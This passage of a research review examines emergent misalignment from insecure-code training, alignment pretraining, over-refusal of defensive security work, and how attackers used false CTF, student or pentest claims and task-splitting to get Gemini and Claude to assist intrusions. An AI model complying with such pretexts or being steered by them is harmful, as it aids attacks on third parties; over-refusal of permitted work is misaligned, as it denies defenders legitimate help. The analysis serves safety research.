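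Mixing bad examples with good ones doesn't reliably remove the problem either, which matters because a web corpus is always a mixture. Dubiński's team trained GPT-4o on data that was 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. It gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions, but 22.3% when its instructions asked for answers formatted as Python code. The team also trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on a mixture containing bad security advice, and it seemed fine until the questions ended with a request to explain things to a complete beginner.

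Training a model on its own answers weakens the effect but doesn't always remove it. The researchers tested this with false trivia answers instead of code. They told GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly, then fine-tuned it on those answers with the same instruction attached. When they repeated the instruction at test time, the model gave misaligned answers to 11.6% of the unrelated questions, compared with 21.6% for a version trained on wrong answers from a Qwen model. Similar or opposite instructions had no effect on the version trained on its own answers. In a second test, training on a model's own answers weakened the effect considerably in DeepSeek-V3.1 but not in Qwen3 32B. Web tutorials are written by other people, so in this respect they resemble answers from another model, the less favourable case.

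### Examples to follow and documents to read

All of these experiments train a model on an assistant's answers. Most hacking tutorials are documents with no assistant in them, and a model may treat the two differently. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested this by putting text in the prompt instead of training on it. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of harmful financial or sports advice, either as earlier answers by an assistant or as documents to consult, and then asked it unrelated questions.

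Presenting the advice as an assistant's answers raised the rate of misaligned replies by 30.0 percentage points for finance and 31.6 for sports. Presenting it as documents left the rate below 1%. But when the researchers told the model to continue in the style of the financial documents, the rate rose from 0% to 68.0%. Grok 4.1 had a smaller gap between answers and documents, and several other models had none.

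A tutorial might therefore influence an assistant's behavior much less than a conversation containing the same commands. The evidence is indirect, since putting a document in a prompt, unlike training on it, doesn't change a model's weights.

### Rewriting harmful web text

*Safety Pretraining* changed documents in the corpus. It scored web text for harm from 0 to 5 and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of the text. Another model rewrote each passage scored 1 to 3 to keep the information but explain why the subject was sensitive or dangerous. Some rewrites took the form of lectures or podcasts. In one example, the caption of a postcard showing a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child.

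The team turned text scored 4 or 5 into the refusal conversations described earlier, then turned those into articles with moral lessons. Straight after pretraining, the model trained on ordinary data completed harmful prompts 44% of the time, compared with 11% for the model trained with the team's changes. After the same instruction and safety training, all the models refused nearly every harmful request. The differences returned when the team fine-tuned the models on arithmetic, which weakens refusals. The table shows how often the models then complied with harmful requests.

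| Pretraining data | Complied with harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Unaltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Text scored 0, plus rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |

In the full system, the team also inserted a warning tag into harmful text during pretraining and steered the model away from wording likely to produce the tag. That lowered the figure to 8.4%.

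These results support the third link in the chain, survival through post-training. The models looked alike after safety training, but their pretraining still affected how much of the safety training lasted. A test of a newly released model could miss such a difference.

These experiments provide less evidence about framing. The model trained on rewritten text complied less often than the one trained on unaltered text, but its training data also left out everything scored 4 or 5. A fairer comparison would exclude the same text from both models' data, then train one on the original passages scored 1 to 3 and the other on the rewritten versions. The rewriting also changed the content to make the passages safe to read, whereas an ethical hacking course keeps its commands. The added context discouraged the harmful act, as the reflections in *Beyond Safe Data* do, but a course introduction usually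 doesn't.

A follow-up by Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, introduced the rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons at the start of pretraining, or after 20% or 60% of it. Until then, the models trained only on safe text. A fourth model never got the added material and was the least safe base model. With ordinary text generation, the safest base models got the material after 20% or 60% of pretraining. Introducing it earlier made harmful and harmless text easier to tell apart in a model's activations, and reduced refusals of ordinary requests. An earlier start also means more of the added material in total, so the experiment doesn't isolate timing. Still, like the toxicity experiments, it suggests that models need some exposure to harmful subjects to handle them well.

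### Stories about how AIs behave

Pretraining text can also affect a model's conduct by describing how AIs behave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. The first learned from ordinary web text, and the second from web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary web text plus invented documents, such as news articles, research papers and science fiction, which made up about 1% of the data. One model's invented documents showed AIs behaving badly, and the other's showed them behaving well.

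The team tested the models on 4,174 situations with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. For example, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers or to the AI itself. The team drew some situations from articles and others from textbooks. The invented documents covered only the situations from articles, with nearly 3,000 documents of each kind per situation, so the situations from textbooks test whether the effect spreads. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action.

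| Pretraining data | Situations from articles | Situations from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The effect of the good examples lasted through post-training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained with those documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. Adding documents only at the very end of base-model training worked nearly as well. After post-training, a model trained this way chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had about ten times as many documents spread throughout base-model training.

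After the same post-training, the model trained on the bad examples chose the misaligned action less often than the model trained on ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that training on more examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct, as Li and colleagues found with text from 4chan. An association learned in pretraining can therefore persist, fade or reverse, and nobody can tell which from the base model alone.

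This is the best evidence that descriptions in pretraining text can change what an assistant later chooses to do. But choosing between two written options is much simpler than deciding how to answer a stranger, and the team had the resources for only one training run per dataset. They also found that the documents about well-behaved AIs did not prevent emergent misalignment.

The amount of added text is comparable to the amount of security text on the web, which is between 0.1% and 0.6% of FineWeb by the RedSage and Primus counts. So security text is probably common enough to have an effect. But the invented documents explained at length what an AI should do, and why, in situations like those in the test, while hacking tutorials rarely mention AI assistants.

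### Teaching a research exemption before post-training

One experiment did put a stated purpose into documents of this kind. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) continued training a 120-billion-parameter base model on 300 million tokens of invented documents, mixed with an equal amount of its earlier training text. The documents describe AIs that behave normally except in a special mode, where they may misbehave so that safety researchers can study the misbehavior. An invented word, new to the model, marks this mode.

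The researchers then taught the model to chat and fine-tuned it on 18,447 examples of risky financial, medical and sports advice, with instructions placing it in the special mode. Outside the mode, it gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model with no such preparation. Across six tests of broader misalignment, the averages were 17% and 41%. Using the invented word in the fine-tuning instructions without first training on the documents did not help, so the improvement depended on what the documents had taught the model about the word.

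A purpose described in documents can thus change what a model learns from later examples of bad behaviour. However, the method did not work reliably on models of 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. Instructions similar to those used in fine-tuning also brought back some of the misalignment, even without the invented word. Ordinary inoculation prompting, which needs no special documents, worked at least as well. The invented word is also as artificial as Lee and colleagues' marker token.

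### From insecure code to hacking requests

The insecure-code experiments are about the assistant's motives. The educational requests help because they give the assistant an innocent reason for writing flawed code. When someone asks for an exploit, the model has to judge the user's motives instead, and the possible victim is a third party. A model could learn that an assistant in a security class is not malicious without learning that everyone who mentions a security class is honest.

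Most of the tests measured misaligned conduct, not refusals. Tan's team ran one refusal test, using StrongREJECT, a benchmark of forbidden requests on many subjects. Models trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction gave slightly more harmful answers than models trained on the same code without it, but the difference was small enough to be chance. The instruction almost eliminated broad misalignment but did not measurably protect refusals. Tan's team had expected refusals to weaken, because models trained this way learn to follow instructions in general. If educational requests have the same effect, a model trained on them could behave well in most respects and still be too willing to help an attacker.

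Security training might make a model comply only when the user mentions a course. The 7.1% rate for GPT-4.1 in the conditional misalignment findings gives this idea some support, since classroom wording changed the model's behaviour. But the wording brought out misconduct such as sexist remarks, which is quite different from helping with an attack, and GPT-4o barely changed.

Researchers could test this with the datasets from the original experiment. They would fine-tune copies of one model on the secure, insecure and educational versions, then ask each copy for help with attacks with no reason, with a classroom reason, and with an irrelevant sentence of the same length. If the classroom reason raised compliance more in the educational copy than in the other two, and the irrelevant sentence did not, then training on educational requests would have made the model more responsive to that purpose.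 Repeating the test with documents instead of conversations, added before post-training, would match much more closely how models learn from the web.

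## Refusals of legitimate security work in deployed models

Deployed models sometimes refuse people who are defending a network or testing one with permission. Researchers call the refusal of a legitimate request over-refusal. Records of over-refusal show which requests a finished product treats as safe or dangerous, but not what causes it to treat them that way.

### Refusals in a student defence competition

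The most detailed record is *Defensive Refusal Bias*, which Campbell and colleagues at Scale AI published in March 2026. They analysed 2,390 prompt-response pairs from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. Student teams in this contest defend live systems against professional attackers, so the researchers treat every refusal as a mistake.

The models refused 291 prompts, or 12.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. All three date from 2024.

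The models refused 30.5% of prompts with attack vocabulary, such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of prompts without it. They refused 21.8% of prompts with an authorisation claim, such as a statement that the user was on the defending team, compared with 11.6% of prompts without one. They refused 50% of prompts with both attack vocabulary and an authorisation claim.

Refusal rates also varied widely by task. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (making a computer's settings more secure), 34.3% of those about malware analysis and none of those about log analysis. Some of these categories may contain very few prompts, since 7 refusals in 16 prompts would give 43.8%.

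### How few prompts contained a claim

The published rates imply how many prompts were in each group. The overall refusal rate is an average of the rates with and without a feature, weighted by the number of prompts. The share of prompts with the feature is therefore the overall rate minus the rate without it, divided by the difference between the two rates:

- **Attack vocabulary:** (12.18 − 11.2) / (30.5 − 11.2) = 5.1%, or about 120 prompts. The only whole numbers that reproduce both published rates are 36 refusals in 118 prompts.
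- **Authorisation claims:** (12.18 − 11.6) / (21.8 − 11.6) = 5.7%, or about 135 prompts. The paper's significance test fits a lower number, nearer 110.
- **Both, among the 118 prompts with attack vocabulary:** (30.5 − 28.7) / (50.0 − 28.7) = 8.5%, or 10 prompts.

The table gives one set of counts that fits the published refusal rates, assuming that 133 prompts contained a claim.

| Prompt contains | Prompts | Refused | Rate |
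|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2,149 | 231 | 10.7% |
| Authorisation claim only | 123 | 24 | 19.5% |
| Attack vocabulary only | 108 | 31 | 28.7% |
| Both | 10 | 5 | 50.0% |

The 50% rate comes from five refusals in ten prompts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%. Campbell's team call the rate particularly striking and conclude that claims amplify the apparent risk. But if claims made no difference to prompts with attack vocabulary, ten such prompts would still produce five or more refusals about 15% of the time.

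The more general link between claims and refusals doesn't depend on those ten prompts. Among prompts without attack vocabulary, the models refused about 19% of those with a claim and 11% of those without one.

That link does not show that the claims caused the refusals. Campbell's team compared different requests, not two versions of the same request, although they describe the prompts with and without attack vocabulary as semantically equivalent. Students may have made the claims mainly when their request looked bad or when a model had just refused them. Either habit would make claims more common among refused prompts even if the models ignored the claims.

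The team also ran a test closer to a matched comparison, using a language model to rewrite the prompts without the claims. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. In the example they print, a student wants a program that tries default passwords on every web application on a network, to train competitors. Llama 3.3 refused the original and answered the rewritten version. But the rewriting changed "competition" to "challenge" and kept a training purpose, so the request still had an innocent explanation.

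Chance could account for part of the drop. The paper describes the rewritten prompts as ones the models had refused. If the team reran only those, the refusal rate could only go down, because models don't always give the same response twice and would have answered some of the prompts on a second try even without the rewriting. Rerunning the original prompts unchanged would show how much of the drop was chance.

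### What counted as a refusal

Campbell's team detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "potentially malicious" and "could be used for". A helpful answer about firewalls might well recommend blocking potentially malicious traffic, and the search would count it as a refusal. Such phrases are probably most common in answers about malware and system hardening, the tasks with the highest reported refusal rates.

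The search for authorisation claims has a similar problem. Its terms include "our network", "competition" and "defender", so it would count a question about Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, as a claim. The team did not count "PowerShell" as the attack term "shell", but they list no exception for Defender.

Three members of the team checked 200 responses by hand. The phrase search had marked 50% of these as refusals, the human majority marked 35%, and the two agreed on 80% of the responses. These figures imply that 35 of the 100 responses the search marked as refusals were not refusals, and that 5 of the other 100 were.

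The team conclude that their refusal rates are upper bounds. But if the same error rates applied to the whole dataset, the search would have counted about 102 ordinary answers as refusals and missed about 105 real refusals. The total would be about right, even though a third of the labels counted in it were wrong. Comparisons between groups are less reliable, because the errors probably vary with the subject. The error rates are also uncertain, because the team's sample of 200 contained 100 marked refusals, whereas a random sample of that size would have contained only about 24.

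### Why embeddings predicted refusals and keywords barely did

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so that similar texts get similar numbers. Campbell's classifiers predicted refusals well from embeddings (0.827) but barely better than guessing from attack vocabulary and authorisation claims (0.572). Campbell's team infer that models respond to a request's meaning rather than to simple keywords.

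The keyword classifier scored low mainly because the keywords are rare. Its two yes-or-no features can sort prompts into only four groups, and about 90% of these prompts have neither feature. The classifier has to give all of those prompts the same score, even though they include about four fifths of the refusals. With the counts in the table, even the best ranking of the four groups scores only about 0.56, so the classifier did about as well as it could. Its low score doesn't show that the models ignore the keywords when they do appear.

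A prompt's embedding reflects its subject and tone as well as any attack words. The request for a password-guessing program contains none of the eleven words on the team's attack list, but its embedding would probably still be close to those of other requests for attack tools.

Repeated prompts could have inflated the embedding score. The 291 refusals come from 2,390 responses, about 800 from each of the three models. If all three received the same prompts, copies of a prompt could have appeared in both the classifier's training data and its test data. Copies would also help explain why, on average, 32.7% of a refused prompt's ten nearest neighbours were also refused, compared with 12.3% for answered prompts.

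### Measurements before and since

In *CyberSecEval 2*, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) at Meta measured models' false refusal rate, which they defined as the percentage of harmless prompts that a model refuses because it mistakes them for unsafe ones. They wrote harmless security prompts that might look malicious and gave them to models from Meta, OpenAI and Google. Several models refused fewer than 15%, but CodeLlama-70B refused 70%.

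Bhatt and colleagues attribute direct refusals of technical requests to safety training, saying that such refusals are unlikely without it. The average rate at which models helped with cyberattacks fell from 52% in their late 2023 tests to 28% in their early 2024 tests. They take this as a sign that developers had begun to address the problem, though the two averages cover different sets of models.

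Newer models vary much more. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested AI agents on offensive and defensive security work in July 2026. The offensive tasks were the 39 challenges in Cybench, which come from hacking contests and have the agent attack a target in an isolated environment. The defensive tasks were 31 questions from Splunk's Boss of the SOC, a contest in which analysts use security logs to investigate a defaced website and a ransomware infection. Each agent tried every task three times, for a total of 117 offensive and 93 defensive attempts.

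| Model | Refusals, offensive (of 117) | Refusals, defensive (of 93) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 117 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 106 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 2 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 0 | 0 |

Taking part in a hacking contest is legitimate, so the refusals of offensive tasks are over-refusals in the ordinary sense, but they are consistent with Anthropic's stated policy. Anthropic's description of Fable 5's classifiers lists penetration testing and exploit development as high-risk uses that the company expects to block until it can limit access to people it trusts. The same list describes log analysis, incident response, malware reverse engineering and security education as benign. By that standard, Fable's only mistakes in this test are the five refusals of defensive tasks, a rate of about 5%.

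The defensive test may understate how often models refuse defensive work. The contest data is old and public, and Claude Opus 4.8 earned half the points from the questions alone, without seeing the logs. A model that recognises a well-known exercise might refuse less often than it would with a new attack. The two columns also aren't strictly comparable, because Kassianik and colleagues counted offensive refusals only when the attempt failed, while a defensive attempt could include a refusal and still earn points.

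Whether the company has approved an account may affect refusals more than anything in the request. After OpenAI verified the researchers' account, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on the offensive challenges rose from 9.4% to 87.2%. Kassianik's team don't attribute the whole change to verification, because the runs took place at different times and OpenAI may have altered the service in between. Sol's score on the defensive questions fell from 91.4% to 78.8%, so something else probably changed too. But the model's earlier failures on the offensive challenges were plainly not due to a lack of skill.

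Developers publish less informative figures. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that the model's safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average, and that the older Opus 4.8 answers instead when they do. That average covers everything people use the model for, so it doesn't measure how often the safeguards interrupt security work.

### Complaints from defenders

In July 2026 an autonomous AI system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that its staff tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions with leading commercial models. The log was full of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model they could run on their own machines. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging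 Face* identifies the blocked models as Claude Opus and Fable.

This account comes from one company, but it describes a real incident in detail, and the work involved is on Anthropic's list of benign uses. It also suggests why the contest produced so few defensive refusals. The contest agents searched logs to answer particular questions, whereas Hugging Face submitted attack material in bulk. A long series of attack commands may trigger a classifier regardless of what the user intends to do with them.

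In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) uses the incident to argue that security teams should track how often models refuse them and have a fallback model ready. Bianco works for Talos, the security research group at Cisco, and Cisco has its own open security model. He writes that switching models delayed Hugging Face's response. Hugging Face mentions no delay, and reports finishing in hours an analysis that would usually take days. It adds that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

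Researchers who look for flaws in software have similar complaints. Antipov (2026) summarises interviews by the news site TechCrunch in *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей*. Chris Anley of the security company NCC Group explained that testers often have to exploit a flaw to find out whether it is dangerous, so blocking exploits also blocks defensive work. Some researchers who had been vetted by a developer said the same request could still get a full answer one day and a refusal the next. Chris Thompson, who runs RemoteThreat, thinks these policies push law-abiding specialists towards Chinese open models.

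Refusals are only part of the reason for that move. According to Antipov, the exploit company Crowdfense prefers local models for finding and exploiting flaws because the material then never leaves its own network. An undisclosed flaw can be worth millions of dollars. Other researchers in the article don't see the filters as a serious obstacle, because they use AI only for preparatory work such as explaining unfamiliar code.

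An engineer's blog post, ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), shows how one complaint can cover both mistaken and intended blocks. The engineer asked Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a product he was working on. It found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped it. Anthropic's list describes fixing such a flaw as benign, so the block was probably a false alarm. But the engineer also complains that Claude won't help him test whether public exploit code could work against his services, which is much closer to the exploit development Anthropic means to block. He rejected Anthropic's verification programme because it takes days and requires identity documents, and used the open model GLM 5.3 instead.

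These accounts show that the safeguards interrupt real defensive work, but not how often, since people whose requests go through have little reason to write about it.

Users also can't easily tell why a model refused. Matt Suiche, a security specialist, told TechCrunch in June that Fable's safeguards seemed "keyword based", because even a request for secure code triggered them. A classifier trained on meaning could also block that request if its developer had set it to block anything close to an attack.

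Anthropic replies that it blocks such requests on purpose to leave a safety margin. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and expected users to find this frustrating. The later Fable 5.1 lets anyone use it to search source code for flaws, but Anthropic again chose a wider margin because the model is more capable. Anthropic and OpenAI both block fewer requests from vetted users.

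Saxe (2026) rejects this trade in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*. Saxe, who helped write CyberSecEval 2, argues that developers should make these abilities widely available and monitor for abuse, because attackers can already use open models that nobody monitors. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends partly on how many attackers use commercial models anyway, which refusal counts don't measure.

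### What refusals reveal about pretraining

Pretraining on a corpus full of attack techniques could in principle produce these refusals, because a model might learn from news reports and criminal forums to associate words such as "payload" with wrongdoing. But post-training on examples of refused hacking requests would also lead a model to refuse similar-sounding defensive requests, and a classifier trained on such examples would have the same effect.

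The 2026 evidence favours the later causes. As with version 5.1, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as one model with different safeguards, so web text can't explain why one blocks work that the other permits. More capable models are also stricter. Anthropic gave Sonnet 5 safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.7 and 4.8 because it is much less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos 5. In the contest tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused far more than its smaller siblings, Terra and Luna. Models that one company releases together probably share much of their web text, so deliberate policy explains these differences better than web text does.

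The 2024 models' refusals are harder to interpret. Llama 3.3 has open weights, and anyone can run it without a separate classifier, so its refusals probably came from the model itself. But nobody has compared how it and a base model from the same family respond to the competition prompts.

The finding on authorisation claims is also inconclusive. If models had learned from coursework to trust a stated purpose, a claim should have made refusal less likely, but in the competition data it went with more refusals. The difference in the underlying requests could explain this, or post-training could have reversed an association that the base model had. Linder and colleagues avoided the first problem by putting different preambles before the same request, but they tested only models that had already been through post-training.

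To separate the causes, researchers would need an open model whose developer has released the base version, each later stage of training and the training data. The comparison could run as follows:

1. Write each legitimate security request in two versions that ask for the same thing, one in neutral words and one in attack vocabulary. Add a true defensive purpose to some copies and an irrelevant sentence of equal length to others.
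2. Give all the versions to the base model in several simple user-and-assistant formats.
3. Repeat the test after each stage of post-training.
4. Post-train another copy of the base model in the same way but without any security examples, and test that too.
5. Test the finished model with a safety classifier switched on and off.

People should judge the responses, or at least check the judgements, because a base model often gives a useless answer without refusing.

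Suppose, with invented figures, that the base model refuses 5% of the neutral versions and 15% of the versions with attack vocabulary. The neutral rate stays at 5% throughout, while the rate for attack vocabulary rises to 30% after post-training and 45% with the classifier on. The attack vocabulary then adds 10 points in the base model, and post-training and the classifier each add another 15. If the model copy trained without security examples also reached 30%, the 15 points from post-training would have come from refusals on other subjects spreading to security. The same subtraction for the versions with a stated purpose would show whether stating a purpose already lowers refusals in the base model and whether post-training strengthens or reverses that effect.

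The 10 points in the base model could still come from chatbot transcripts or from refusals that the developer added to the corpus. To trace the effect to security training material, researchers would have to change that material and pretrain the model again.

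## Whether a claim of education or defence predicts benign intent

The students in the defence competition were all legitimate users, so a model that accepted every purpose they stated would have been right every time. A public chatbot also gets requests from attackers, some of whom give the same reasons. How much a stated purpose should raise or lower suspicion depends on how often legitimate users and attackers each give one.

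### The likelihood ratio of a claim

The likelihood ratio of a sign is how much more often malicious users show it than benign users do. If the ratio for claims of education, defence or research is above 1, a claim is evidence of malice. If it is below 1, a claim is evidence of benign intent, and at exactly 1 a claim carries no information. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines this ratio with the base rate, which is the share of malicious users before anyone considers the claim:

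odds of malice given a claim = odds of malice beforehand × likelihood ratio

Suppose, using invented figures, that 1% of requesters are malicious, and that 60% of the malicious ones and 20% of the benign ones claim a legitimate purpose. Malicious requesters are then three times as likely to make the claim, so a claim raises the odds of malice from 1:99 to 3:99, a probability of 2.9%. The table shows the same calculation as counts for 100,000 requesters.

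| | Malicious | Benign | Share malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims a legitimate purpose | 600 | 19,800 | 2.9% |
| Makes no claim | 400 | 79,200 | 0.5% |

About 97% of people who make a claim are benign, compared with 99% of all requesters, so a claim does not make someone more likely to be benign. Claimants are almost six times as likely to be malicious as people who make no claim, but refusing them all would turn away 33 honest people for every attacker and miss the 400 attackers who gave no reason.

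The base rate matters as much as the ratio. If 30% of requesters were malicious, as might happen with a few very specific requests, the same ratio of 3 would mean a 56% chance that someone who made the claim was malicious.

A claim of education or defence can be strong evidence of malice only if benign users rarely make one. If 70% of benign users make such a claim, then even if every attacker does too, attackers are only about 1.4 times as likely to make it (100/70).

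### Comparing requests of the same kind

People probably explain themselves more when their request looks bad, and this can reverse the ratio. Suppose that, among the same 100,000 requesters, all 1,000 attackers and 9,000 of the benign users ask for help with an attack technique, and 70% of those benign users give a legitimate purpose. The other 90,000 benign users ask about something else, and only 15% of them give a purpose. The totals are the same as before, but the people who asked about attack techniques now divide as follows.

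| Asked about an attack technique | Malicious | Benign | Share malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims a legitimate purpose | 600 | 6,300 | 8.7% |
| Makes no claim | 400 | 2,700 | 12.9% |

Within this group the ratio is 60/70, or about 0.86, so a claim is slight evidence of benign intent. Across all requesters, a claim was evidence of malice, but only because people who ask about attacks make more claims and include all the attackers. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

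A model deciding whether to answer can already see the request, so the ratio of benign to malicious intent among requests of that kind is more useful than a single ratio for all users, which could be misleading.

### Why a free claim loses its value

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that take no effort to make and that the listener can't check. Most of the purposes users state in a chat are cheap talk, and their value as evidence changes once a model acts on them.

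Suppose a developer finds that 60% of benign requesters claim an educational or defensive purpose and only 20% of attackers do. The ratio of the attackers' rate to the benign requesters' rate is one third, so trusting claims looks sensible, and the developer trains the model to answer people who make one. Attackers who get a refusal now have a reason to add a claim, which takes a few seconds. If 90% of attackers make one, the ratio rises to 1.5 and a claim becomes weak evidence of malice. Honest users who get refusals have the same incentive, and once nearly everyone makes a claim, the ratio is close to 1.

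Distrusting claims doesn't work for long either. If the model treats a claim as suspicious, attackers will stop making it, while students who don't know about the policy will keep explaining their coursework. The claim would then be evidence of benign intent again, until the developer started trusting it and attackers went back to using it.

Some attackers have learned which claims get a model to help them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a group with links to China that asked Gemini, Google's model, to find weaknesses in a system the group had already broken into. Gemini declined to give details. When the group claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag competition, Gemini gave information that could help exploit the system. According to Google, the group then made the same claim in many of its requests over several weeks, including ones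 about phishing and about tools for controlling a hacked web server.

Some attackers don't bother to claim a benign purpose, so a model can still learn something from careless ones. An admission of bad intent is also much better evidence than a claim of good intent, because honest users have no reason to make it. But it mostly exposes the less capable attackers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) observes that open malice often shows that an actor isn't very sophisticated, since capable ones keep their requests plausible. Anthropic was writing about biology, where it found researchers in state-supported programmes presenting their work on venoms and toxins as largely therapeutic, but the reasoning applies equally to security.

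### Why a checkable claim keeps more of its value

A claim of education or defence remains useful evidence of benign intent if attackers find it harder to make than honest users do. Requiring proof that costs money doesn't ensure this. A training certificate that costs a few hundred dollars would deter a bored teenager, but a state intelligence service could pay for it more easily than most students could.

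A check works better because a false claim can fail it. A penetration tester could show a contract that the client confirms, or a website owner could prove control of the site by placing a file on it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that half of benign requesters pass a check and 2% of malicious ones do. The ratio for passing is 2/50, or 0.04. If 1% of all requesters are malicious, only 0.04% of those who pass will be. Among those who don't pass, 1.9% will be malicious, which is still low because many honest people won't have the right papers or won't want to send them.

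Attackers will also try to get round a check, and its value depends on how many succeed. If 10% of them passed instead of 2%, the ratio would rise fivefold, to 0.2. One way round is to use someone else's access. Several of the criminals in Anthropic's September 2026 report ran their attacks with access keys they had stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the activity appeared to come from the keys' legitimate owners. Another group tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and every attempt failed.

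A check also confirms only the specific fact it tests. Someone can prove that they work for a security company without having a client's consent for today's test, and proof of that consent is weak evidence of what they will do afterwards with a new flaw.

### Attackers who claimed a legitimate purpose

The most serious known case of a false defensive claim is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations and got into a handful of them. Its operators claimed that they worked for legitimate security companies and were running defensive tests. Claude then did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, from looking for flaws to sorting stolen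 data by intelligence value.

Anthropic describes this role-play as the key to getting Claude to take part. That may be right, but the operators also divided the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate, and Claude might have done many of them for someone who gave no reason. Anthropic doesn't report giving Claude the same tasks without the claim, which would show what the claim added.

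The claim protected the group only until the attack had gone on long enough to trigger detection. Anthropic then banned the accounts as it found them over the next ten days. At its peak, the group's system was sending several requests a second. The operators' behaviour over time was therefore better evidence about them than their initial claim.

Google's reports describe several other claims by state-backed groups:

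- An Iranian group that had run into Gemini's refusals claimed to be a student finishing a university project, or someone writing a paper or article on security. Google Threat Intelligence Group adds that the group pasted in a script containing the address of its own control server and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt its operations.
- A Chinese group known as APT31 claimed to be a security researcher trying out a tool, and had Gemini analyse ways into particular targets in the United States. The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) comments that this blurs the line between a routine security assessment and reconnaissance for an attack.
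- Another group, UNC2814, claimed to be auditing the software of a device such as a router. The case appears in the May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026).

The last of these shows why "true or false" can be too simple a test. Google calls the scenario fabricated, but the group does seem to have been looking for flaws in such devices, as an auditor would. The request was misleading because it suggested that the results would go to someone who would fix the flaws. A model could have checked every technical detail of the request without finding a contradiction.

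UNC2814 also told Gemini to act as a senior security expert. This instruction sets the model's role and makes no claim about the user, but Google treats role instructions and claims about the user as parts of the same method. Anyone counting claims in misuse records would need to separate the two, because honest users also tell models to act as experts.

Google notes that the requests in the capture-the-flag case would have been harmless from a real competitor. The attackers picked roles in which their requests would be normal. Competitors, students, researchers and auditors also appear often in security training material, so a model trained on the web has probably read many honest examples of each.

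### Attackers who made no false claim

Attackers have other ways to get help, which is a reason to doubt that close to 60% of them claim a legitimate purpose. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its hacking case studies include a Russian espionage group, a data-theft gang and a lone political activist, and none of them mentions an attacker claiming that the work was a test or a course. The attackers may have made such claims without Anthropic reporting them, since the case studies concentrate on what the attackers built and stole rather than how they persuaded Claude.

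The clearest false claims in that report concern weapons. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau claimed a customer wanted German-made magnetic sensors for civilian biomedical work, but Anthropic believes the manager's customers were mostly in the Russian government and defence industry. It isn't clear whether the claim was aimed at Claude or at the suppliers. In another case, someone Anthropic links to a Chinese defence manufacturer posed as an American defence manufacturer while drafting plans for an anti-torpedo system.

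Many of the others left out their purpose instead of inventing one. An Iranian actor building malware made ten openly malicious requests for every one that Claude accepted, but got further by splitting the work into small web-development jobs over several sessions. A group in Yemen hid that its guidance software was for rockets and missiles. To a model, such requests look like the great majority of ordinary requests, which also come with no stated purpose.

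Some attackers could have truthfully told a model that they were students. A Chinese-speaking espionage group in the same report targeted about fifty organisations. Two of its members were undergraduates in a computing department, and one of them had been an intern at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive security at another. A check of university records would have confirmed that both were students.

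A member of the data-theft gang claimed to have earned $2,000 and $5,000 through HackerOne, a service that pays researchers for reporting flaws. The member said the money came from two of the companies that this person broke into and extorted. If that is true, the attacker could have shown a real record of defensive work for those victims.

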